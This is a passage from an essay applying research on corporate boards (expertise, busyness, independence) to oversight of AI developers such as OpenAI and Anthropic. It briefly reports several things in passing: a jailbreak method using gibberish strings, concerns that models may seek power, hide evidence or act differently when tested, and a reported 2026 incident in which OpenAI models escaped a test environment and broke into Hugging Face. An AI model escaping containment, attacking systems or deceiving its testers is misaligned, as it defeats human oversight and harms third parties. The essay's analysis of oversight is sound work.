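Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, partly avoided this difficulty by measuring earnings management with abnormal accruals, which do not depend on anyone getting caught. They followed 445 large American companies, excluding banks and utilities, from 2000 to 2007. They counted independent directors as industry experts if they had been directors or executives at another company in the same industry. On average, 23% of the independent directors on an audit committee qualified.

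Raising that share from zero to 40% was associated with a fall of about a quarter in abnormal accruals. The study compared different years at the same company, so permanent differences between companies cannot explain the fall. The result also held when the researchers predicted a company's number of industry-expert directors from the number of companies in related businesses near its headquarters. Having many such companies nearby makes these directors easier to recruit but should not otherwise affect the accounts. The chance of deliberate misreporting in a given year fell by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 8.4%, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

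Some of the study's more detailed results are useful for designing an AI board. Industry experts made a clear difference on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, but not on the board as a whole. Executive experience in the industry from the past ten years helped, but older experience, or experience only as an outside director, had no clear effect on accruals. The benefit appeared mainly at companies that outsiders found hard to judge and where the chief executive had a strong financial incentive to manipulate earnings.

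By analogy, an AI developer should look for someone who recently held a senior job at another developer, and put that person on the committee that reviews safety tests. Ten years may be too long a limit in this field, because in December 2016 nobody had yet published the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

Wang and colleagues found no clear benefit from a larger share of financial experts on the committee. This need not contradict Agrawal and Chadha, who studied much smaller companies and mostly compared having no expert with having at least one. The typical committee in Wang and colleagues' study had four members, including one financial expert, and a second expert may add little. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2006) found that financial expertise reduced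 earnings management at companies whose other governance was weak. If the same is true of safety, safety experts should be especially valuable at AI developers, where outside checks are less mature than in accounting.

### Injuries, recalls and data breaches

Evidence about directors with safety expertise would be more useful than evidence about accountants, but there is very little. *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on how boards affect health and safety at work and found "a total lack of research on the basic mechanics" of the relationship between the two.

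Researchers have done more work on other qualities of directors, such as independence. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang studied a 2003 stock exchange rule that made listed companies fill at least half their board seats with independent directors. According to Legal Dive, workplace injuries fell by 9% at companies that had to change their boards, and the chance of breaking federal safety standards fell by 17%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) reports that workplaces also became much safer when companies made their audit committees fully independent. This is encouraging for boards without specialists, since the new directors did not have to be safety experts. But the findings may not carry over to frontier AI, because the hazards in a warehouse are familiar and a company that wants fewer injuries already knows roughly what to do.

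A safety expert might also question the injury figures. NACD, an American association of company directors, points out that recorded workplace injuries fell from 3.3 to 2.4 per 100 workers over a decade, but the death rate stayed flat at about 3 per 100,000. Many companies measure safety only by the injury rate, so their directors can congratulate management on a record year when workers are as likely to die as before. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting that its chatbot gives fewer harmful answers every quarter. Those answers matter, but a fall in their number does little to show whether a model has become less likely to help someone make a biological weapon.

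Research on data breaches has the same detection problem. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* that companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach, mainly when the committee was new. The committees may have uncovered breaches that other boards would have missed, or companies may have created the committees because they were already easy targets. If the first explanation is right, anyone who judged the committees by the number of known breaches might abolish the ones that worked.

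None of this research directly tests whether a director who understands a dangerous technology is more likely to find a problem that management plays down. The case for putting AI safety experts on boards rests mostly on the accounting studies and on the common-sense view that it is hard to recognise a bad test without knowing what a good one looks like.

### Banks that knew what they were buying

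The main evidence that expertise doesn't make companies safer comes from banks. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it.

Minton and colleagues' 2010 draft covered between 193 and 322 institutions a year, each with more than $1 billion in assets. They defined experts broadly, to include bankers, finance executives, professional investors, and professors of finance, accounting, economics or business. Even so, only about a quarter of independent directors qualified, and more than a fifth of the banks had none who did. At JPMorgan Chase, two of the twelve independent directors qualified at the start of the crisis.

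In that draft, a typical increase in expertise (one standard deviation) went with an extra fall of 5% in a bank's shares during the crisis, when the average fall was 40%. Once the researchers accounted for property loans, mortgage-backed securities and reliance on deposits, the link disappeared in the full sample but persisted among the larger banks. Large banks with more experts also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses.

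The experts may have understood the risks well. Minton and colleagues suggest that a director who is loyal to shareholders and knows finance will see that shareholders keep the gains from a successful gamble while others bear part of the losses, because deposits are insured and governments rescue large banks. Alternatively, the experts may have been comfortable with complicated products that would have frightened other people. The researchers could not determine which explanation is right, or rule out that banks with an appetite for risk had recruited more experts. They found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp their plans.

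Other researchers have reached conflicting results. Fernandes and Fich (2009) studied 398 American banks and found that those with more financially experienced outside directors had better returns in the crisis, failed less often and received less bailout money. Minton and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own results to differences in the banks, the statistical controls and the measure of expertise, which for Fernandes and Fich was years of banking experience. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) examined 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany and found that more financial expertise went with more risk and no better performance.

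Expertise does not guarantee caution, but that does not mean banks should avoid directors who understand banking. This can be reconciled with the accounting studies because almost every accountant agrees that false revenue is an error, whereas the right amount of risk for a bank depends on whose money is at stake and what the directors want.

AI developers are more like the banks in this respect. If a model causes a disaster, much of the harm will fall on people who own no shares in the company. A machine learning expert on the board could understand a worrying test result, consider the profits, and vote to release the model anyway. So it matters what a company's experts care about, as well as what they know.

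### Enron's accounting professor

Enron hid debts and inflated its profits even though an accounting expert chaired its audit committee. The chair, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school who had joined the board in 1985.

The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed 13 current and former Enron directors and obtained more than a million pages of documents. Its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), concluded that the board had "knowingly allowed Enron to engage in high risk accounting practices". In the subcommittee's view, the directors saw many signs of trouble over several years and chose to ignore them. They also let the chief financial officer set up and run investment funds, known as LJM, that did business with Enron and profited at its expense, a conflict of interest that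 directors could recognise without advanced accounting expertise.

The directors said that management had misled them. If so, a distinguished accountant and his colleagues could not see through what management told them. But if the senators were right that the board had enough information and failed to act on it, a better accountant would not have helped much.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations nevertheless recommended that stock exchanges require the head of every audit committee to have expertise in accounting or financial management. The recommendation was sensible, given what Agrawal and Chadha found across 318 companies, but Enron would have met the requirement, which shows that a board can comply with such a rule and still fail completely.

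The kind of expertise may have mattered too. Minton and colleagues would have counted someone with only a professorship as an expert, but Agrawal and Chadha required a professional qualification or experience in corporate financial management. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit came from executive experience. Someone who has prepared a company's accounts under pressure to hit a target knows where people hide things, and someone who has run safety tests a week before a launch may know this too.

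### The specialists at OpenAI

Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. His research includes adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. In 2023, he and several colleagues showed that strings of apparent gibberish could get chatbots to answer requests they were supposed to refuse. His experience of breaking safeguards that other people thought were strong is directly relevant to judging management's claims about the strength of a model's safeguards.

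Until September 2026, he was the only specialist in machine learning or AI safety among the outside directors on either OpenAI board. Then the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and evaluated advanced models for the US government.

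Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can listen and presumably argue there, but he votes only on the Foundation's board and its safety committee. If Wang and colleagues' findings carry over, the safety committee is a reasonable place for him, because the experts who made a difference were on the committee responsible for their field.

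Christiano also kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body where he had worked on testing models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This reduces an obvious conflict of interest, but it also means the center can no longer use one of the few people with this expertise to evaluate advanced AI.

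In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he believes a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could lead people to lose control of AI permanently and catastrophically. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Taken literally, these figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, if control has not already been lost. He warns that the figures express a subjective belief and do not come from a precise model.

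He also writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, though he is encouraged by how seriously the other committee members take it. He worries that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, which could speed up progress enormously. He also worries that because developers train models to earn as much reward as they can, some models may learn to seek power and hide evidence of what they have done.

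These views could affect how well he detects problems. The bank directors seem to have favoured risk, or at least not to have been wary of it. A director who believes that models may learn to hide what they have done is likely to ask how the testers would know if one had. He may also raise more false alarms, and colleagues who expect him to worry may start to discount what he says. A few false alarms seem acceptable given what is at stake.

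Christiano says that by joining he neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by behaviour and results they can verify. That is good advice for anyone inclined to treat his appointment as proof that those practices are sound. His appointment is evidence that OpenAI's safety committee has more knowledge than it did in August, but there is no public record yet of how the committee has used that knowledge.

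### The argument over Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic, by contrast, has no AI safety specialist among its trustees or outside directors. Critics say the trust's appointees therefore cannot oversee the company seriously. They argue that directors who have never studied the risks have to rely on management to tell them which risks matter, and that part-time directors will not catch up by working harder.

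Defenders reply that governance is a skill in its own right. People have long run boards, often during bitter disputes, and have learned how executives get around them. An AI researcher on her first board may not know that she can demand a document, insist that the minutes record her objection, or meet the other directors without the chief executive. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which requires them to be good judges of people but not to read test logs.

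Regulatory experience can also be closer to safety expertise than critics admit. Drug companies normally have to state before a major trial what result would count as success, because otherwise they could search the data afterwards for a favourable one. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, would know to ask whether Anthropic set the pass mark for a safety test before or after it saw the results. The answer could reveal that a company had played down a problem, at Anthropic or any other developer. He would be less likely to know whether the test measured the right thing, or whether the model had behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

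The defenders' argument is fairly strong for the trustees and much weaker for the directors. A trustee can ask respected researchers whether a candidate is any good, but a director reading a misleading summary of a test may not realise there is anything to ask about.

Anthropic's board has plenty of AI expertise. Dario Amodei has worked on AI safety for a decade and probably understands the risks better than most specialists the trust could appoint. But he is also the chief executive, and the board is supposed to check his account of those risks. His expertise does not help the other directors detect problems he might prefer to play down, and it may even make them less likely to look.

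The trustees could easily settle much of this dispute by giving the board's vacant seat to someone who has designed or run safety tests at another organisation.

### One expert among generalists

In accounting, Agrawal and Chadha found that companies with at least one expert on the board restated less often. They also describe the opposite possibility, which they call the "complacence" story, in which the other members stop checking because someone better qualified is doing it. The board is then worse off than before if the expert is too busy or wrong. The accounting result may not carry over to AI boards, because the other members of an audit committee usually know some accounting and can follow an argument about revenue, while the other members of an AI board may be unable to tell whether the expert has made a mistake.

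Adding an expert to a board can make it less likely to spot a problem if the other directors defer to the expert. Suppose that nine generalists each have an independent 10% chance of spotting a problem. The chance that at least one of them does is 61%. Adding an expert with a 50% chance raises this to 81% if the generalists keep looking, but lowers it to 50% if they leave the search to the expert.

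However, nine directors who read the same slide will tend to miss the same things. If they would all catch a problem or all miss it, their combined chance of catching it is only 10%, and an expert improves it greatly even if everyone else stops paying attention. This is probably the case for a subtle flaw in a test for deception, but any experienced manager could notice a launch date that left no time for testing. Generalists should therefore defer to the expert about whether a test is technically sound, and keep asking their own questions about deadlines, missing results and who wrote the summary.

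The expert also has to persuade the other directors. Suggestive evidence comes from research on women directors, who like lone experts have often been a small minority on the board. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* examines 4,271 recalls of medical products between 2002 and 2013. According to The Conversation's *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*, companies with at least two women on the board recalled life-threatening products almost a month sooner than companies with none. Companies with three women were faster still, while companies with only one were no faster than those with none.

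A study of workplace safety at 266 companies, described in TUN's *Female Leadership on Corporate Boards Boosts Workplace Safety*, found that women directors had more influence when they held powerful positions on important committees. One of its researchers said that such directors feel more comfortable speaking up and that their ideas get more traction. This is only an analogy, but a lone scientist on a board of bankers could well have the same trouble being heard as a woman on a board of men. The status findings discussed earlier suggest that the trouble will be worse if the chief executive is famous and the scientist is not.

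A second expert can support the first when he is right and tell the other directors when he is wrong, which would help with both isolation and deference. Boards can also hire outside advisers, but advisers have no vote and leave after presenting. OpenAI's safety committee now has two specialists, Kolter in attacking models and Christiano in alignment. If they interpret the same test result differently, the generalists will at least learn that the result is open to argument, and they can ask to see the tests behind it.

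## Busyness: whether directors have the time

Directors who ask to see the tests behind a result also need time to read them. Both specialists on OpenAI's safety committee have other jobs. Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, according to Inside Philanthropy, and Christiano still advises the US government.

### The limits of counting seats

Researchers usually call a director busy if she sits on three or more boards, and most of them count only listed companies. The number of seats is easy to look up, but it is a poor measure of how much time a director has. If each seat takes five hours a week, a retired executive with three seats counts as busy with 15 hours of work. A chief executive with one outside seat doesn't count as busy, even if he also works 60 hours a week at his own company.

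Several people who oversee AI companies also run other organisations. Robin Vince runs BNY and David Vélez runs Nubank, and each sits on both of OpenAI's boards. Most studies would not count those seats because OpenAI is not listed. Vas Narasimhan runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. Two of Anthropic's four trustees also run organisations. According to Kahn, Neil Buddy Shah heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security.

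Stein and Zhao (2019), in *Independent Executive Directors*, studied outside directors who were full-time executives elsewhere. They compared the same directors at different times, treating bad results at a director's own employer as a sign that he was distracted. The companies he helped to oversee did worse at those times. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, already sets a stricter limit for chief executives than for other directors. It recommends voting against a chief executive who sits on more than two outside boards.

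At an AI company, one event could distract several directors at once. If criminals used a model to break into banks, Vince and Vélez would have to deal with their own banks just when OpenAI's board needed to find out what had gone wrong.

Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How valuable are independent directors*, estimated that outside events seriously distract about 20% of independent directors in a typical year. Those directors attended fewer meetings and resigned more often. They also traded less in the company's shares, which the researchers took as a sign that they knew less about the company. Wang and Verwijmeren (2018), in *Director attention and firm value*, found that when trouble hit an unrelated industry where a company's directors held other board seats, those directors missed more of the company's meetings and the company's value fell.

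### Frauds and dismissals

Beasley (1996), in a study of how the make-up of a board relates to fraud in a company's accounts, compared 75 companies that had committed such fraud with 75 that had no known fraud. Fraud was more likely where outside directors held more board seats at other companies, and less likely where they had served longer or owned more of the company's shares. Having an audit committee made no significant difference.

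Beasley could only count frauds that someone had caught. If busy boards are also worse at catching fraud, more of the frauds at their companies stay hidden, and the true link between busyness and fraud is stronger than the one he found. But the link may have another cause. Careless managers might prefer directors who are too busy to scrutinize them.

In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, Fich and Shivdasani (2006) classed a whole board as busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable, and investors valued them less highly relative to their book value, which is roughly their worth according to their accounts.

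Busy boards were also less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. Independent but busy boards were no more likely to do so than boards dominated by the company's own managers. A board can hardly miss poor results, so this was a failure to act on a known problem. But directors who are slow to act on figures in front of them also seem unlikely to look for a problem that management has played down.

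Investors apparently thought busyness was harmful. When a busy outside director left, the company's share price tended to rise. When a director became busy by taking another board seat, the share prices of the companies she already served tended to fall.

### Mergers and deaths

These comparisons don't show whether busy directors cause poor results. Successful people are offered more board seats, and struggling companies may have trouble finding directors with time to spare. Two later studies therefore used events that changed a director's workload for reasons unrelated to the company being studied.

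*Busy directors and firm performance* (Hauser, 2018) uses mergers to study what happens when directors have more time. Suppose a director sits on the boards of companies A and B. Another company buys A and dissolves its board, so she has more time for B, although nothing has happened at B. Hauser found that companies in B's position became more profitable and more valuable, and that the directors were more likely to join board committees. The gains were especially large when the director lived far from B's headquarters, as one would expect if time was the problem. Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021) repeated the study on a longer sample and confirmed the main result.

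Daniliuc and colleagues also found larger gains when A and B were in different industries. One possible reason is that a seat at a similar company teaches a director things she can use at B, so losing it has a drawback as well as a benefit. Losing a seat may also make a director work harder to keep her remaining seats, even if she was never short of time.

*Distracted directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) studies deaths that add to a director's workload. When a director or chief executive of company A dies, some of the surviving directors have to take on extra committee work there. If one of them also sits on the board of company B, she has less time for B. The study compares B with companies whose directors also lost a colleague at A but did not have to take on his committee work. Share prices fell only at companies whose directors had taken on the extra work. This comparison helps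 to separate the loss of time from other effects of a death, such as grief or bad news about A's industry. In her digest of the study, Sanders (2015) reports that the quality of monitoring also fell.

The two studies agree even though one looks at directors whose workload fell and the other at directors whose workload rose, so it is hard to attribute the results to something other than busyness. Neither measured whether directors found hidden problems, and a safety problem might not affect profits until it caused an accident. Still, reading test results takes at least as much concentration as reading financial accounts, and a distracted director is likely to do less of both.

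Busy directors may harm prestigious AI boards less than these averages suggest. Masulis and Mobbs found that directors work harder for their more prestigious boards, so a director who is short of time might neglect a smaller company first. But Stein and Zhao's results suggest that a sitting chief executive will probably put their own company ahead of any outside board.

### Good advisers, weaker monitors

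The main evidence in favour of busy directors comes from young companies. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are busy boards detrimental?*, found that busy boards were common at newly listed companies and made them more valuable. In an earlier version, which Lowry presented at the Tinbergen Institute (2010), 49% of newly listed companies with venture capital backing had busy boards. Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao (2018) found a similar pattern outside the United States, where busy boards were associated with lower value and profits in general, but higher value and profits at young companies.

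Field and colleagues argue that busy directors may be weaker monitors but excellent advisers. A director who has helped three companies go public can tell a fourth, in a ten-minute phone call, which bank to avoid, because she learned this on her other boards. To monitor the fourth company, she has to learn facts about it that she can't learn elsewhere, and perhaps read several hundred pages.

*Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?* (2018) supports this distinction. It found that directors' connections to other boards helped with advice on strategy but had no significant effect on monitoring, which it measured by the quality of financial reporting. That quality depended mostly on how busy directors were. When directors' workloads fell, monitoring improved less if they were serving chief executives or finance chiefs, apparently because they did not spend the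 time they gained on the board. So asking Vince or Vélez to give up another outside seat might do little for OpenAI.

Companies new to the stock market need advice on dealing with public investors, so busy directors should be most helpful to Anthropic around the time of its listing. But Field and colleagues found the smallest benefits at Forbes 500 companies, which are large and established and probably need monitoring more than advice. Anthropic already resembles them in size, since investors valued it at $965 billion in May. And even if its busy directors increase its share value, that is little evidence about the risk to people who own no shares.

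### Too much to process

In *Are boards designed to fail?*, Boivie, Bednar and colleagues (2016) go further than the research on busy directors and doubt that part-time boards can monitor large companies at all. Most earlier research was about whether directors had the right incentives and abilities. Boivie and colleagues treat a board as a group of people who must obtain, process and share information, and they look for what makes this harder.

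The researchers find obstacles at the level of the director, the board and the company. A director may have a demanding job elsewhere, a board may seldom meet, and a company may be too large and complicated for outsiders to follow. Better incentives do not remove these limits, because a director who would lose her reputation in a scandal does not gain more hours in the week. In FM magazine, the researchers suggest that shareholders and regulators may expect more than current boards can deliver.

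This paper reviews existing research and includes no test of its own. "Designed to fail" is a strong phrase, because boards do sometimes find things out, as the early Theranos directors did. The argument is most convincing about continuous monitoring. A board has a better chance of overseeing a single decision with a set date, such as whether to release a model, because directors can make time to read about one subject.

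### How long the safety reports take to read

Developers publish a system card with each major model, a report on what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. A rough calculation shows how much of a director's year it would take just to read them. It uses these assumptions:

- A part-time director spends 260 hours a year on the company. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, every outside director then on its board, including Kolter, appears at an average of five hours a week.
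- The company releases eight models a year, each with a system card of 200 pages. Both figures are hypothetical.
- The director reads 20 pages an hour, or one every three minutes. This is fairly fast for technical material that she has to understand.
- A full-time committee member works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks, or 1,840 hours a year.

The eight system cards total 1,600 pages, which take 80 hours to read. Directors also need to check earlier results, question the testers and discuss the answers with colleagues, so the second row of the table adds two hours of follow-up for every hour of reading.

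| Task | Hours a year | Share of a part-time director's year | Share of a full-time member's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the system cards | 80 | 31% | 4% |
| Reading and follow-up | 240 | 92% | 13% |

A part-time director who did the job properly would have 20 hours left for the accounts, executives' pay, strategy and everything else. The full-time member would have 1,600 hours, and could spend some of that time watching tests or talking to the people who run them.

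The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the system cards were only 60 pages long, a part-time director could read all eight in 24 hours, or 9% of her board hours for the year. If she read only 10 pages an hour, the 200-page versions would take 62% of those hours. The estimate of five hours a week is also doubtful. OpenAI gave the same number for every outside director and for Altman's work at the nonprofit, so it looks more like a standard estimate than a record of anyone's time. Directors may work far longer before a major release.

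Committee members could divide the reading, but then only one member would have read each report, and the others would have to trust her. Five directors with 260 hours each have only 1,300 hours between them, less than one full-time employee works. They could use an AI model for the first reading, but they would then depend on its selection of what mattered, and at an AI company it might be one of the models under review.

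### How often the overseers meet

There appears to be no public figure for how often OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee meets. OpenAI should know, because it stated in the same tax return that its board and committees document their meetings as they happen. It promised in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. If OpenAI has kept that promise, the committee has presumably met, or at least held a call, before each major release.

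Kolter gave some evidence of the committee's activity when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions or requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. This is encouraging, because directors usually must read the results to know which data are missing.

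The same group points out that every committee member is a part-time director, and that there is no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. By September 2026 the nonprofit had hired several people to work on grants and general operations. Even two full-time analysts would have more hours than the five directors in the example above.

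Anthropic's trustees do not seem to have a published meeting schedule either. They could probably choose a good director with a few long meetings and some phone calls. But Kahn reports that they also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks, which would require them to keep up with each new model.

Meetings before releases may also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain describes a warning sign in the preceding weeks, when AI agents crashed one of OpenAI's internal servers on 4 July. The company patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee, but a committee that met once a month would have needed a special meeting over a holiday weekend to discuss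 the crash before the tests resumed.

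## Independence: whether directors are willing to press management

Even if someone had told the committee about the crashed server, a director would still have had to ask management why the tests were about to resume, and to ask again if the answer was glib. Directors find this harder if they depend on the chief executive for income, friendship or their board seats.

### Passing one test and failing another

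A director is formally independent if she meets a stock exchange's or a statute's test of having no material tie to the company. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director fails if she works for a business whose payments to or from the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater. If her employer has revenue of $50 billion, it can spend $1 billion a year on the company's products before she fails that part of the test, although the board must also judge that she has no other material tie.

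Financial independence is stricter than formal independence. It means that no decision before the board would make much difference to the director's own wealth. The exchange does not treat share ownership as a bar to independence, so a director with $5 million of the company's stock can be formally independent without being financially independent.

A director is socially independent if she has no friendship or shared loyalty that would make a quarrel with management painful. Her independence of appointment depends on who chose her and who can remove her.

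A retired judge might be independent of the chief executive in every way except that they are old friends who shared a room at college. She owns no stock, has never done business with the company, and was elected by a body he does not control. Yet a banker who owns $5 million of stock but barely knows him may find it easier than she does to accuse him of hiding a failed safety test.

### Outside directors and known frauds

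Most early research counted outside or formally independent directors, because companies publish that information. Beasley matched fraud companies with others of similar size in the same industry, and found that outsiders made up a larger share of the board at the companies with no known fraud. *Board Composition and Corporate Fraud* (Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma, 2004) found a similar pattern in American frauds from 1978 to 2001. According to Accounting Today's *Study* (2004), the paper matched 133 accused companies with 133 others, and the accused companies' audit, compensation and nominating committees were also less independent.

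Other researchers found no link between board independence and legal or accounting problems. Schnake, Fredenberger and Williams examined 180 financial companies from 1998 to 2002 in *The Influence of Board Characteristics on the Frequency of 10-K Investigations*. They found no significant relationship between the share of outside directors and the number of investigations and lawsuits a company faced. Agrawal and Chadha likewise found that companies with and without restatements had equally independent boards.

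These null results do not show that independence is useless. Suppose that 9% of companies with ordinary boards commit fraud and a third of those frauds are discovered, so that 3% of the companies have a known fraud. Suppose also that very independent boards halve the rate of fraud to 4.5% and double the chance of discovery to two-thirds. The share of companies with a known fraud is still 3%, so a researcher who counts known frauds will find no difference, even though the independent boards are better at both preventing and detecting fraud.

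The favourable results have the same weakness. But the null results are evidence against the idea that a company can expect far less trouble just by adding directors who meet a stock exchange's definition of independence.

Workplace injuries fell at companies that had to add independent directors, which is more encouraging. An injured worker is also more like the victim of an AI accident than a defrauded shareholder is.

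### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Directors may feel loyal to a chief executive who helped to choose them, even if they have no other tie to the company. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) calls directors co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. In its sample of large, medium and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010, 47% of directors on the average board were co-opted. Only 35% were both formally independent and already on the board when the chief executive took office.

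Boards are normally more likely to force out a chief executive when results are worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option weakened this link by about two-thirds. Chief executives with co-opted boards also earned more, and their pay was no more closely tied to results. The share of formally independent directors explained little of this, and independent directors who were co-opted behaved much like other co-opted directors.

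Co-option could be a symptom of something else, such as success that makes a chief executive both powerful and hard to fire. To test this, Coles and colleagues used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required most directors of listed companies to be independent. Companies that fell short had to appoint new directors under the sitting chief executive, which also made their boards more co-opted. The main results mostly held up. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) reports that the number of co-opted directors has been rising ever since.

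Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, studied the detection of hidden problems, which a board might be good at even if it is slow to fire a failing chief executive. They followed 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006 and identified 309 fraud cases in which the authorities or plaintiffs had named the chief executive. For each company, they calculated the share of directors, and the share of the four top executives below the chief executive, who were appointed during the chief executive's tenure.

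When either share was higher, companies were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to get caught. Frauds also took longer to discover, and chief executives were more likely to keep their jobs afterwards. Because undetected frauds can't be observed, the researchers estimated two equations together, one for committing fraud and one for getting caught, and controlled for how long the chief executive had been in office. The results depend on how well the model separates committing fraud from getting caught.

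The results held when the researchers checked them using the deaths of executives and directors. These deaths create vacancies for reasons unrelated to fraud, and the current chief executive can help fill them. According to a summary of the researchers' 2014 draft, *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, an independent audit committee was the only one of the usual safeguards that helped offset the effect.

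This is the most relevant evidence on independence for AI companies. By analogy, the independence of the committee that reviews safety tests matters most, and a board should worry about who appointed the executives who brief it as well as who appointed its members. The analogy is imperfect because a fraud in which the chief executive is named usually requires his involvement. A team leader can downplay a safety test without the knowledge of the chief executive, who might be furious to find out.

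Outsiders often cannot tell who proposed a director. *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) studied a 2003 American rule that required companies to disclose who had recommended each new independent director. Companies did not disclose this for 74% of those directors. Where they did, the source was a search firm in 44% of cases, an independent director in 30%, and the chief executive or another executive in 20%. Companies that did not name a source may have relied on the chief executive more often.

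Loyalty can also affect the rules a board writes in advance. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt clawbacks, which let a company take back executives' pay. The link was stronger when a clawback was more likely to be used. An AI company's board might be similarly reluctant to tie bonuses to honest reporting of safety tests.

### Friends and admirers

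*It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) looked for social ties between directors and chief executives, such as having attended the same university or served in the same branch of the military. By the conventional definition, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were socially independent too. Boards that were independent in both senses paid chief executives less, and their chief executives' pay and dismissal depended more closely on results.

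It is less clear whether these ties help to conceal misconduct. Khanna and colleagues found that appointment by the chief executive had a significant effect on fraud and its detection, but shared schools, employers and clubs did not. *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud* (Kedia and Prabhala, 2010), which used American enforcement cases from 2000 to 2006, did find a link between connections and fraud, but it depended on how the two people knew each other. A former colleague may be able to tell when a chief executive is bluffing, while an old friend may prefer not to find out. Rejecting every candidate who has met the chief executive would be a mistake, especially in AI safety, where nearly all the experts know each other.

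A company can also fill its board with people who have no ties to management but already like what it does. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studied stock analysts who joined the boards of companies they had previously covered. Most of them would have passed a test of formal independence as directors. Before their appointment, 82.0% of their recommendations were to buy, compared with 56.9% for other analysts. The appointed analysts were also worse than average at their jobs. After the appointments, the companies manipulated their earnings more and performed poorly.

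The equivalent in AI would be a commentator who had always praised a developer's safety work and then joined its board. The OpenAI Foundation did nearly the opposite when it appointed Christiano, who criticised the whole industry, including OpenAI, on the day he joined. His appointment suggests that it was not looking for an uncritical supporter.

### Doubts that nobody voices

Directors who owe management nothing may still keep their concerns to themselves. In *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (2005), Westphal and Bednar examine pluralistic ignorance, a mistake groups often make in which each member has doubts but concludes from the others' silence that they have none. Suppose six directors all find a test result alarming. Each sees that the other five look calm and keeps quiet, which leads the others to think that director is unconcerned too.

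Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized listed companies. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, directors of struggling companies tended to keep their doubts about strategy to themselves when nobody else voiced any, and the companies persisted with their strategies. The magazine also describes a small health charity in Denver whose board spent months discussing an illegal needle exchange that most members privately opposed. When one of them objected, several others quickly agreed with her.

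Directors were most likely to stay silent when they came from different backgrounds and had few friends on the board. A director who knows her colleagues well can ask one of them before a meeting whether a result bothered them too. Close-knit boards do sometimes suppress dissent, but this finding complicates the usual advice to recruit strangers from many fields. Directors may do best with some distance from the chief executive and some friendships with each other.

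Westphal suggests appointing a devil's advocate, or having members write down their concerns anonymously for the leader to read out. An AI company's board could easily do either before discussing a major release. The original research was about business strategy, where everyone could see the poor results. Doubts about a sabotage test seem even easier to keep quiet, and a banker who suspects a problem with the test also has to worry about looking foolish.

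### Independence from whom?

More independence may not always help a board detect problems. Directors with no ties to the company or to one another might stay silent, and managers may tell a tougher board less.

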